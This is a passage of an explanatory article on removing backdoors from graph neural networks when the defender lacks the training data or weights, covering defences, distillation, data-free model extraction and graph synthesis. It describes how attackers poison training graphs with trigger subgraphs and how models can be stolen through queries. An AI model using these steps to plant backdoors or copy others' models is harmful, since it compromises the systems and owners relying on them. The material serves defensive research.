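# Removing backdoors from graph neural networks without their data or weights: surrogate graphs and distillation

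## What is a backdoor in a graph neural network?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of objects and the links between them. People use GNNs to flag fraudulent payments and fake accounts, predict the properties of molecules, and recommend products. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model assign any input containing a certain pattern (the trigger) to a class chosen by an attacker (the target class). The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not expose the rule.

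Backdoors get into models because few owners control everything that goes into them. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024), the first survey of the subject, describes owners who hand training to an outside company, collect training data from the internet or download a finished model from a public repository. Someone who downloads a model may never see its training data, and someone who only rents access to it will not see its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) either. The survey suggests two ways to try to remove a backdoor under these limits. The owner can query the model to synthesise artificial graphs and then fine-tune on them, or train a new model to copy the old one's normal behaviour but not its response to the trigger. Both methods depend on how a GNN computes its answer and how the backdoor gets into it.

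### Graphs and message passing

A graph $G$ consists of nodes and edges, which join pairs of nodes. For $n$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ table with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. Each node $v$ can also have node features, a list of numbers $x_v$ that describes it. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are documents, the edges are citations, and the features record which words each document contains.

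A GNN works by message passing: it repeatedly recomputes each node's numbers from the node's own numbers and those of its neighbours. The survey writes one such step, or layer, as

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right).$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers for node $v$ after $l$ layers, starting from the features $x_v$, and $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. The function $\phi$ pools the numbers of the node and its neighbours, for example by averaging. $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the version most often used as a test model. Its $\phi$ is a weighted sum in which neighbours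 with many links count for less. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) showed that at least eight earlier models fit one common scheme of this kind.

Suppose three nodes form a chain, A–B–C, and each has one feature, which is 6 for A and 0 for B and C. Let $\phi$ be the plain average and the weight be 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 0 | 0 |
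| After one layer | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After two layers | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1 |

After two layers, C's number depends on A's feature even though no edge joins them, because the feature reached C through B. In general, a node's result after $K$ layers depends on everything within $K$ steps of it. If we add an edge between A and C, every node averages the same three numbers and ends up at 2. The starting features have not changed, so an attacker who can only add or delete edges can still change the model's output.

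The model uses the final numbers differently depending on the task. In node classification, it assigns a class to each node of one large graph. Kipf and Welling did this on Cora, a network of 2,708 documents and 5,429 citation links, where the model sorted documents into seven classes after training on 20 labelled examples of each. In graph classification, every input is a separate graph and gets a single class. The model therefore needs a further step, the readout, which combines all the nodes' numbers into one summary that does not depend on node order. If the readout is an average, it gives 1.72 for the chain above and 2 for the triangle, so a classifier with its boundary at 1.9 would put them in different classes.

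### How poisoning plants the rule

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, which is called poisoning. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) did this for graph classification in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*. One of their datasets represents each of 1,481 Twitter accounts as a graph of the account, its followers and the users it follows, labeled "fake" or "genuine". In this example, the attacker wants fake accounts to pass as genuine.

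With the default settings, the attacker picks 5% of the training graphs at random, about 49 out of 987. In each one, the attacker picks 13 random nodes and replaces the connections among them with the trigger, a random subgraph with about 80% of the possible edges. The attacker then changes the label of each altered graph to "genuine", and the owner trains the model as usual. The altered graphs have little in common except the trigger and the label, so the model reduces its training error by learning to predict "genuine" when the trigger is present. Later, the operator of a fake account adds the same subgraph to the account's network, and the model classifies the account as "genuine".

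Write $f$ for the backdoored model, $y$ for the true class of a clean graph $G$, $G \oplus \Delta$ for the same graph with trigger $\Delta$ inserted, and $y_\Delta$ for the target class. The attacker wants two things to hold for as many graphs as possible:

$$f(G) = y \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(G \oplus \Delta) = y_\Delta.$$

The first keeps the owner from noticing anything. The second is what the attacker is after.

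The attacker in this fixed-subgraph attack only has to contribute some training data and needs no knowledge of the model. On the Twitter data, the attack worked about equally well on three different GNN designs. Zhang and colleagues also tried drawing a new random subgraph of the same size and density for every graph, and the success rate hardly changed (81% against 82%). They suspect this is because the random subgraphs have similar structures. If so, the model associates the target class with a kind of dense subgraph rather than one exact set of edges, and a defender who searches for the trigger may not need to recover its exact edges.

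The other attack commonly used to test defences is GTA (graph trojaning attack), which Xi, Pang and colleagues presented in *Graph Backdoor* at USENIX Security 2021. A second network, the trigger generator, tailors a trigger subgraph to each input graph. This makes defence harder because two triggered graphs need not contain the same subgraph. The attacker trains the generator and the GNN together so that each adapts to the other. This requires far more control over training than inserting a few bad examples, but an outside company that trains the model has that control. GTA also extends to node classification, where the attacker aims to make the GNN assign every node near the trigger to the target class.

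Some attacks called backdoors exploit a weakness the trained model already has, rather than one planted by poisoning. In *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022) left a trained model's weights untouched and computed the features of a single extra node. Connecting that node to a target node changed the target's predicted class almost every time. The word "removal" fits this case badly because the attacker hasn't altered the model, so there is no earlier state to restore.

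### Measuring an attack

Two numbers describe a backdoored model, and the same two describe how well a defence has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of graphs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. (Zhang and colleagues reserve that term for the model without a backdoor and call the backdoored model's figure "backdoor accuracy".) Attack success rate is the share of triggered graphs that the model assigns to the target class. For $m$ triggered test graphs it is

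$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[f(G_i \oplus \Delta) = y_\Delta\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it does not. The test graphs should exclude those that truly belong to the target class, since a model that gets them right would otherwise appear to be under attack. On the Twitter data the fixed-subgraph attack reached a success rate of 82%, while clean accuracy slipped from 71% to 69%. An owner would hardly notice a drop of that size.

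It is tempting to think that a good defence brings attack success down to zero. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), a paper from outside the graph field, defines the defender's goal in just that way. On graphs the target is wrong, because models that never had a backdoor do not score zero either. Zhang and colleagues measured this directly, counting only graphs from outside the target class:

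| Share of graphs assigned to the target class | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Clean model, trigger inserted | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Backdoored model, trigger inserted | 78% | 82% | 75% |

The first row shows ordinary error. Bitcoin (transactions, licit or illicit) and Twitter have only two classes, so every misclassified graph from outside the target class is assigned to the target class. COLLAB, a set of scientists' collaboration networks, has three classes, but the target class has the most training examples and receives a disproportionate share of the mistakes. The second row adds the errors caused by the trigger's presence alone. The trigger overwrites part of the graph and, in these datasets, also changes the node features, which are counts of each node's links. On COLLAB, this doubles the figure. The backdoor accounts for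 only the gap between the second and third rows, which is 27 points on Bitcoin, 58 on Twitter and 23 on COLLAB. A raw success rate of about 75% can therefore reflect very different amounts of planted behaviour.

GTA gives a further reason for a floor above zero. In *GraphProt*, Yang, Lai and colleagues tested it against GCNs on six datasets, mostly of molecules and proteins. The backdoored models classified 74% to 100% of the triggered graphs as the target class, and clean GCNs classified 9% to 21% of them that way. With the fixed-subgraph attack on the same datasets, the clean figure was only 3% to 9%. *GraphProt* explains that GTA optimises its triggers to push a model towards the target class, which partly works even on clean models. The effect varies a good deal between datasets. On DHFR, a molecule dataset, the clean GCN's rate was 15% under GTA and 2.5% under the fixed subgraph, while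 on NCI1, another molecule dataset, the two rates were nearly equal.

*No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) has a more sensible aim, which is to bring the model back to about the level of one trained on the original clean data. A defence that leaves 15% attack success may have removed the backdoor completely or poorly, depending on what a clean model would have scored. Researchers can train a clean model for comparison, but a defender without the training data has to judge the remaining success rate without knowing the clean model's score.

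### Detection, filtering and mitigation

Defences against backdoors use detection, input filtering or mitigation. Detection establishes that a model or its training data has been compromised. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) uses tools that explain a model's predictions to pick out poisoned graphs in the training set, so it needs access to that set. Input filtering leaves the backdoor in place and tries to stop triggers from activating it. GraphProt, for example, takes a majority vote over pieces of each incoming graph. Mitigation changes or replaces the model so that the trigger no longer works. From here on, "removal" means mitigation.

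Zhang and colleagues argue in *No Matter What You Do* that an owner who detects a backdoor cannot always discard the model, because pre-trained models often take a good deal of money and effort to obtain. They also point out that people who use a third party's model often lack the original dataset, so they cannot search it for poisoned training graphs. Both problems are worse for an owner who cannot train a replacement from scratch.

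### Knowledge distillation

Several mitigation methods and one of the survey's two proposals rely on knowledge distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the idea in its present form as a way to compress large models into small ones. The student learns to match the teacher on a set of inputs called the transfer set. These inputs need not be the teacher's training data, and they need no true labels.

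The student learns mostly from soft labels. A hard label is the teacher's top class, while a soft label is its full list of class probabilities. Suppose a teacher sorts scientists' collaboration networks into high-energy physics, condensed matter and astrophysics, and gives one network the probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The hard label is "high-energy physics". One student matches the teacher's probabilities, while another outputs 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. Training on the hard label treats the two students the same because both give high-energy physics 0.80, but training on the soft label also penalizes the second student for swapping the other two probabilities.

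The standard measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_s) = \sum_i p_{t,i} \ln \frac{p_{t,i}}{p_{s,i}},$$

where $p_{t,i}$ and $p_{s,i}$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to class $i$. It is 0 for the first student and about 0.11 for the second. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) gives the full training objective in its usual form,

$$L = \alpha L_{CE} + \beta L_{KD},$$

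in which $L_{KD}$ is the average divergence over the training inputs and $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification loss against the true labels. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. A defender with no labelled data has to drop the first term and rely on the teacher alone, even though the teacher is the model under suspicion.

One more ingredient is the temperature $T$. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities:

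$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Normally $T$ is 1. A higher value makes the probabilities more even, so at $T = 2$ the teacher's 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 become roughly 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. This helps when the teacher gives one class nearly all the probability, because the other classes would otherwise barely affect the loss. Teacher and student use the same higher temperature during training, and the student returns to $T = 1$ afterwards.

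Soft labels can teach a student about a class it has never seen. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set, yet the student classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly. After the researchers corrected its bias against answering "3", it got 98.6% of them right. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. A student that trains only on clean graphs may well never learn the trigger, since no example in its transfer set contains it, but the experiment with 3s is a reason not to assume so.

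## What can a defender do without the training data or the weights?

Yang and colleagues discuss removal under these conditions only briefly, in a list of open problems near the end of their survey. Users who know that a model has a backdoor ask a defender to remove it, but for privacy reasons the defender sees neither the training data nor the model's parameters. The survey adds few details to the two ideas described earlier. The fine-tuning on artificial graphs would use a "constrained loss", which presumably means a training objective that suppresses the trigger's effect while limiting how far the model's normal behaviour may change. Yang and colleagues call the other idea, training a clean copy of the model, "data distillation".

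The proposal includes no loss function, algorithm or experiment, and as of December 2026 no published system appears to carry out either idea in full on graphs. Researchers have built and tested several of the parts, though often for other purposes, and much of the relevant work is about stealing models.

### What the proposal takes for granted

The passage starts from "the results of backdoor detection", so it applies only after someone has found the backdoor. The survey also lists detection under the same restrictions as an open problem. Yang and colleagues suggest searching for possible triggers with methods that need no gradients, such as optimisation through repeated queries, and then checking whether a candidate is real with a statistical test for extreme values. A successful search would also identify the target class.

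Fine-tuning depends on detection more than distillation does, because the defender must find a trigger before using a loss that suppresses it. A defender who only suspects that the teacher has a backdoor could still use distillation, since the student can train on ordinary graphs either way. But without a trigger to test, the defender cannot measure the student's attack success rate, and so cannot tell whether the distillation worked.

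Synthesising graphs may also weaken the privacy that withholding the training data is meant to protect. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) describes StealGNN, an attack that copies a GNN using generated queries and no real graphs, as a demonstration that structural information leaks even when the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Artificial graphs that resemble the training data closely enough to be useful may therefore reveal something about it. A bank that cannot share its customers' transaction network would want to examine the artificial networks before anyone shared them.

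### "Data distillation" here means knowledge distillation

The survey's term is misleading because dataset distillation starts from the original large dataset, which this defender lacks. *Structure-free Graph Condensation* (2023) defines dataset distillation, or condensation, as synthesising a small dataset that can stand in for a given large one, for example in training. *A Survey on Graph Condensation* (2024) uses the word in the same way for graphs. Condensing Cora, the network of 2,708 documents, might yield a few dozen artificial nodes on which a new GNN trains almost as well as on the full network.

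Yang and colleagues describe using the suspicious model to generate a new one with the same accuracy on the normal task. This is knowledge distillation, with the backdoored GNN as the teacher.

### Why fine-tuning needs the weights

Fine-tuning repeats a small update many times:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A black-box defender cannot compute this gradient or write the new weights back into the model.

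Queries can replace gradients for some purposes. A defender can query the model before and after adding an edge to a graph and measure how much the class probabilities change. Repeating this for many edges roughly shows how the output depends on the input, which may be enough to search for a trigger or shape an artificial graph. But queries don't change the weights, so the defender can't use this method to learn how the output depends on them.

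Taken literally, the fine-tuning idea fails because a defender without the weights can synthesise the graphs but cannot train the model on them. It can work if the defender does have the weights, if the model's owner applies the update, or if the defender trains a replacement model and repairs that instead.

### If the weights are visible

Someone who downloads a finished model from a repository has its weights and lacks only the training data. The survey's opening examples include downloaded models, yet it describes the parameters as unavailable.

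The defender can then fine-tune the model on artificial graphs, as described. The defender can also compute gradients with respect to the input, which usually makes searching for graphs and triggers much more efficient than querying does. The defender can also see the activations inside the network and the raw scores for every class, and can run an unlimited number of queries.

Several mitigation methods for graphs assume this kind of access. In *No Matter What You Do*, Zhang and colleagues present GCleaner as the first backdoor mitigation method for GNNs. GraphNAD, from *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025), also needs a small set of clean graphs. *Fend for Yourself!*, a more recent paper by Zhu, Mao and colleagues, proposes GBHINDER for federated learning, where participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each honest participant downloads the shared model and purifies it, using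 its own trusted history as a reference. Participants therefore have the weights and some knowledge of normal behaviour, whereas someone who has only downloaded a model from a repository would have to get that knowledge from the model.

### If the owner applies the update

The defender could do all the work that needs only queries, then give the artificial graphs, the reconstructed trigger and the loss to whoever holds the weights, who would run the fine-tuning. This fits the survey's description of users who ask somebody else for help, and the fine-tuning method would not need to change.

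BloGBaD, which Yang and colleagues developed earlier with two others, may depend on a similar arrangement. *Black-Box Graph Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes it as removing the backdoor without information about the model's parameters, but their survey lists it as requiring samples and control over training. Someone therefore has to carry out that training, even if the defender never inspects the weights.

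Asking the model's owner to remove the backdoor requires trusting the owner. In an attack like GTA, the outside company that trains the model may be the attacker, in which case asking is pointless. An honest owner might cooperate, but the user can check the result only through queries. If the user tests only one reconstructed trigger, an owner in a hurry could pass by blocking that exact subgraph and leaving the backdoor in place. In the Twitter experiment, freshly drawn random subgraphs worked almost as well as a fixed one as triggers, so the user would do better to test many different subgraphs of similar size and density.

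### If the defender trains a replacement

A defender who can only query a model can still train a new one to imitate it, and will have the new model's weights. Security researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing, because a competitor can use it to copy a commercial model. In data-free extraction, the person copying the model has no real graphs, so they have to generate graphs to use as queries.

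*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve extraction attacks on ten public graphs and concluded that stealing a GNN is easy at medium query budgets. Using a different architecture for the copy reduced its agreement with the original but did not prevent extraction. Copying was harder on graphs where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. Three of the attacks were data-free, and on most datasets they were competitive with those that used real data.

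These experiments measure fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the copy $g$ agrees with the original $f$. That is only part of what a defender wants. A copy that agreed with a backdoored model on every possible input would contain the same backdoor. In the notation used earlier, with $G$ a clean graph and $G \oplus \Delta$ the same graph with the trigger inserted, the defender wants

$$g(G) = f(G) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(G \oplus \Delta) = f(G).$$

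The copy should match the original on clean graphs and ignore the trigger. High fidelity on an ordinary test set is evidence that the copy matches the original on clean graphs, but it doesn't show whether the copy ignores the trigger.

Some evidence on distillation comes from watermarks. A model's owner can plant a backdoor as a watermark, then recognise stolen copies by their response to a secret trigger. Zhao and colleagues found that several watermarks worked reliably on the protected model but lost most of their signal in the distilled copy. However, *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks* (2021) reports that distillation transferred the watermark along with the normal task. A defender therefore cannot rely on distillation alone to remove a trigger. If the trigger survives, the defender can combine the survey's two ideas by fine-tuning the copy, but any accuracy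 lost in fine-tuning adds to the loss from distillation.

The queries can also be real public graphs. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) covers large graph models pretrained for use on many tasks. In one experiment, the attacker did not know which datasets the victim had been pretrained on, but queried it with other public graphs and still obtained a high-fidelity copy. If a defender's task resembles a public dataset, this may be easier than generating graphs from nothing, though it is no longer strictly data-free.

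*Dagger* (Song, Jia and Palanisamy, 2026) argues that data-free attacks on GNNs need a lot of computation, train unstably and send statistically unusual queries that monitoring systems can easily detect. An honest defender would send the same kind of queries, so the provider could reasonably suspect theft.

### Soft-label and hard-label access

The service may return soft labels, which include the model's confidence in each class, or only hard labels, which don't. Song and colleagues note that providers often restrict outputs to hard labels for security and privacy, and that this makes it harder for the copier to learn the boundaries between classes from a small number of queries.

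Soft labels also let the defender raise the temperature afterwards, even if the service always uses $T = 1$. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives the same result as dividing the raw scores by $T$:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

In the physics example, taking the square roots of the probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and rescaling them so they sum to 1 gives 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, as before. A defender who sees only a hard label can't do this, because the label doesn't include the probabilities.

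The difference probably matters more for finding a trigger. Suppose a candidate trigger raises the target class's probability from 5% to 35%, while the correct class stays ahead at 60%. A defender with soft labels sees this increase and can refine the candidate, but with hard labels the prediction is unchanged, so the candidate looks useless.

For copying, hard labels can be less of a handicap than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues tested three data-free attacks on Computers, a network of nearly 14,000 Amazon products with links between products that people buy together. At the two smallest of their five query budgets, the copies agreed with the original this often (mean and standard deviation over three runs):

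| What the copy trains on | Smallest budget | Twice that budget |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 67.5% ± 12.4 | 73.7% ± 18.1 |
| Hard labels | 43.9% ± 8.1 | 28.4% ± 20.5 |
| Hard labels, with a penalty when two copies disagree | 72.9% ± 5.5 | 66.7% ± 14.2 |

Plain hard labels do badly here, though the drop at the larger budget may well be noise, given only three runs and such widely spread results. Training two copies and penalising disagreement between them recovers roughly the soft-label result, and Zhao and colleagues name Computers as one of the datasets where the plain hard-label attack is unusually weak. Song and colleagues also cite an earlier study, by DeFazio and colleagues, in which hard labels gave even higher fidelity than soft ones. Still, a copy with agreement of around 70% would be a poor replacement for a working model, so a defender would need a larger budget than these whichever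 labels the service returns.

A defender's options also depend on what a query may contain. In graph classification, the defender submits a whole graph and can insert anything into it. In node classification, the service may accept only a node and a small neighbourhood, or may store the graph itself. A defender who cannot submit an altered graph cannot test a subgraph trigger. Song and colleagues found that the published code for many extraction attacks queries the full graph even where the paper describes more restricted access, so some reported fidelities are probably higher than a defender with a limited interface could achieve.

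### What existing defences need

Most recent defences avoid these difficulties by assuming that the defender has the training data, including the poisoned examples, and can train a model from scratch. The six below all work mainly on node classification. They look for poisoned nodes or triggers in the training graph, then train a model in a way that cancels their influence. They differ mostly in what they treat as a sign of poisoning.

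*DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) looks for small changes to the graph that switch a node's predicted class, and prunes the subgraphs that best match a trigger. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (RIGBD; Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) deletes random edges and looks for nodes whose predictions change sharply, as happens when a node loses its link to a trigger. *DShield* (Yu, Ma and colleagues) trains one model without labels and another with them, then looks for nodes that the two models represent differently. *LoSplit* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the training loss on poisoned nodes settles unusually early.

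The two newest defences are meant to handle a wider range of attacks. *A2GBD* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent by reinforcement learning to choose among repairs to suspicious nodes, such as cutting edges or smoothing features. CoGBD, from *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), picks out nodes whose features fit badly with those of their neighbours.

The table compares these with three systems that do not follow the same pattern. One is GraphProt, the input filter, which requires only the incoming graph and several model queries, according to *Defense-as-a-Service* (2024).

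| Defence | Weights of the suspect model | Training data | Clean graphs | Are queries alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMGNN | Trains its own model | Yes | No | No |
| RIGBD | Trains its own model | Yes | No | No |
| DShield | Trains its own model | Yes | No | No |
| LoSplit | Trains its own model | Yes | None mentioned | No |
| A2GBD | Trains its own model | Yes | Yes, for one component | No |
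| CoGBD | Trains its own model | Yes | No | No |
| GraphNAD | Yes | No | A small set | No |
| BloGBaD | Not inspected, but someone must retrain | Some samples | Unclear | No |
| GraphProt | No | No | No | Yes, but the backdoor stays |

A defender with only poisoned data might not be able to reproduce the A2GBD results. Du and colleagues write that their agent trains directly on the poisoned graph and requires no clean one, but the component that ranks suspicious nodes uses a GCN that they first train on a "clean, unpoisoned graph".

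These methods can be very effective when the defender has the training data. On Cora, Yu and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 1.3%, compared with 54% for the next-best defence, and kept clean accuracy at 82%. But the results depend on the kind of trigger. In tests by Du and colleagues on the same dataset, RIGBD kept the success rates of three attacks with subgraph triggers below 0.1%, but SPEAR, an attack that changes only node features, still succeeded on 92% of triggered nodes. A2GBD reduced SPEAR's success rate to 0.25%. Pan and colleagues found the same weakness in RIGBD and attribute it to the fact that SPEAR adds no trigger edge for the defence to delete.

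Attack success rates this close to zero are good protection, but they suggest that the defences do more than restore the model that clean data would have produced. Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed every trigger from the training data, trained an ordinary GCN on what was left, and attacked it with triggers from DPGBA, which makes its triggers resemble normal nodes. The attack still succeeded 35% of the time on Cora, where random guessing would give 14%. Du and colleagues measured 0.09% for the same attack on the same dataset with RIGBD in place. The two experiments may differ in their details, but the gap is large, probably because RIGBD explicitly trains the model to lower its confidence in the target class on the nodes it has flagged.

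Little of this is usable by a defender who receives only a finished model. LoSplit requires monitoring the loss during training, which has already ended. The defender can still query the model to see how deleting edges changes its prediction, at least in a simplified form, but this requires a graph that contains a trigger, and the defender may not have one until an attacker sends it. Without the training graph, the defender has to derive both the normal examples and the suspected triggers from the model itself.

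## How can training graphs be synthesised from the model itself?

A trained GNN tends to give high class probabilities to graphs that resemble its training examples, so a defender can use it to approximate the training data. The defender picks a class, starts from a random graph, and keeps changing the graph until the model assigns it to that class with high confidence. Repeating this with different classes and starting points produces a set of artificial graphs for fine-tuning or distillation.

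Deng and Zhang (2021) took the synthesis of training data from a model, which already worked for images, and adapted it to graphs in *Graph-Free Knowledge Distillation for Graph Neural Networks*. Their method, GFKD, uses the teacher's weights, so it suits someone who has downloaded a model and lacks only the data.

### Why edges are harder to optimise than pixels

The image method relies on gradients. Pixel brightness is continuous, so the gradient gives the effect of a slight change in every pixel, and one step can adjust them all. Continuous node features work the same way. But an edge is either present or absent, so it can't be changed slightly. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because 20 nodes have 190 possible edges, which allows $2^{190}$, or about $10^{57}$, different structures.

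One way round this is to let the entries of the adjacency matrix take values between 0 and 1. A GCN can still compute with fractional edges, although Deng and Zhang note that the usual GNN software does not compute gradients for a graph's structure. However, when the defender rounds the entries back to 0 or 1, the graph's class can change. In the three-node example from earlier, one extra edge changed the class by moving the graph's average from 1.72 to 2, and rounding can add or remove many edges at once.

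### Edges as random variables

GFKD optimises the probability of each edge. Every pair of nodes $i$ and $j$ gets an adjustable number $\theta_{ij}$, and the edge between them exists with probability $\varphi(\theta_{ij}) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_{ij}})$. The search minimises the average loss over graphs drawn with these probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}(H, \Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim P_\Theta}\left[C\big(Y, T(H, A)\big) + \lambda R\right].$$

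Here $T$ is the teacher, $H$ the node features, $A$ a randomly drawn adjacency matrix and $Y$ a class picked at random. The cross-entropy $C$ is small when the teacher gives $Y$ a high probability. $R$ stands for penalties that keep the graphs plausible, and $\lambda$ sets their weight.

An edge cannot change slightly, but its probability can. To estimate the gradient, GFKD draws a random number $U_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for every possible edge and builds two graphs from the same numbers. The graph $A^{+}$ contains the edge if $U_{ij} > \varphi(-\theta_{ij})$, and $A^{-}$ contains it if $U_{ij} < \varphi(\theta_{ij})$. Leaving out the penalties, the estimate is

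$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_{ij}} \approx \left[C\big(Y, T(H, A^{+})\big) - C\big(Y, T(H, A^{-})\big)\right]\left(U_{ij} - 0.5\right).$$

Suppose $\theta_{ij} = 0$, so the edge has probability 0.5, and $U_{ij} = 0.9$. Then $A^{+}$ has the edge and $A^{-}$ does not. If their losses are 0.7 and 1.2, the estimate is $(0.7 - 1.2) \times 0.4 = -0.2$. A gradient step of size 1 raises $\theta_{ij}$ to 0.2 and the edge's probability to 0.55. The two graphs also differ in other edges, so the estimate for this edge includes some of their effects, but that noise averages out over many draws.

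This estimate needs only two ordinary predictions with class probabilities, which a black-box defender with soft labels could also obtain. Optimising the features, however, requires backpropagation through the teacher. In some datasets the features are just each node's number of links, or a constant, so only the edges need optimising and a defender could run the search entirely through queries. Deng and Zhang didn't test this, and at their 2,500 steps it would take 5,000 queries per graph.

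GFKD's penalties require further knowledge of the model and its data. Many GNNs use batch normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the mean and variance of their inputs during training. GFKD penalises artificial graphs that produce means and variances different from the stored ones, which requires looking inside the model. A second penalty pushes each node's features towards a single 1 with zeros elsewhere, the format that molecule datasets use for atom types. Dropping either penalty lowered the student's accuracy significantly. The defender also needs a rough idea of how many nodes a real graph has.

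Deng and Zhang trained teachers on 70% of each of six graph-classification datasets and tested on the rest. The table gives the accuracies with a five-layer GCN as the teacher and a three-layer GCN as the student. The last column gives the results when the student was trained on graphs with random edges and features.

| Dataset | Teacher | Student, real graphs | Student, GFKD graphs | Student, random graphs |
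|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 89.5% | 84.6% | 70.8% | 39.1% |
| PTC (molecules) | 63.5% | 60.2% | 57.4% | 43.2% |
| PROTEINS | 76.9% | 76.0% | 74.7% | 56.6% |
| IMDB-B (actors' networks) | 74.3% | 76.4% | 69.2% | 58.5% |
| COLLAB | 81.7% | 80.9% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| REDDIT-B (discussions) | 92.8% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 50.1% |

The artificial graphs clearly carry information that random ones lack, but it is less clear whether they carry enough to train a usable replacement. On PROTEINS the student almost matches one trained on real graphs, but on REDDIT-B, whose graphs average 430 nodes, it scores 19 points lower. The MUTAG result is weaker than it looks because about two thirds of the molecules belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would score about 66%. The PROTEINS result also depends on the architecture. When teacher and student were both graph isomorphism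 networks (GINs), which sum neighbours' features and can distinguish more structures, the student scored 60.4%, compared with 76.7% when trained on real graphs.

Making more graphs helped only up to a point. Deng and Zhang's explanation is that the teacher limits how diverse the graphs can be.

### Training a generator against the student

GFKD searches for graphs that the teacher classifies confidently and takes no account of what the student still has to learn. Zhuang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Free Adversarial Knowledge Distillation for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that this makes the graphs inefficient for teaching. Their system, DFAD-GNN, trains a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a graph, to find graphs on which teacher $T$ and student $S$ disagree:

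$$\max_{\mathcal{G}} \min_{S} \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[D\big(T(\mathcal{G}(z)), S(\mathcal{G}(z))\big)\right].$$

$D$ is the mean absolute difference between the student's and teacher's raw class scores. Training alternates between five updates that make the student agree with the teacher and one that makes the generator produce graphs with a higher $D$. Once the student matches the teacher on one kind of graph, the generator can raise $D$ only by producing another kind, which should keep the graphs varied.

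DFAD-GNN's generator outputs only a table of node features, $F$. The method then computes $\sigma(FF^{\top})$, where the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps every entry to between 0 and 1, and keeps an edge wherever the result exceeds 0.5. It therefore joins two nodes if the dot product of their features is positive. This avoids optimising edges separately, but linked nodes always have broadly similar features, whether or not that holds in the real data.

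DFAD-GNN outperformed GFKD on all six datasets when both teacher and student were GINs. On MUTAG, the student reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for GFKD and 96.7% for the teacher. On REDDIT-B, it reached 75.4%, compared with 92.2% for the teacher. These GIN students kept 82% to 95% of their teacher's accuracy, while students with other architectures sometimes kept only about 75%.

Zhuang and colleagues also measured how much real data was needed to match the data-free result. It took 17.1% of the training graphs on PTC and 5.6% on IMDB-B, roughly 50 graphs in each case. A defender who can obtain a few dozen real graphs, even unlabelled ones, should probably do that before building a generator.

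DFAD-GNN also uses a little information about the training data. Its generator gives every graph the same number of nodes, which the researchers set to the average for the training graphs. Accuracy fell as they moved away from that number.

The most direct successor is ACGKD, from Jia, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Curriculum Graph-Free Knowledge Distillation for Graph Neural Networks*. It returns to fractional edges and draws each one from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1:

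$$s_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \alpha_{ij} + G_{ij}}{\lambda}\right).$$

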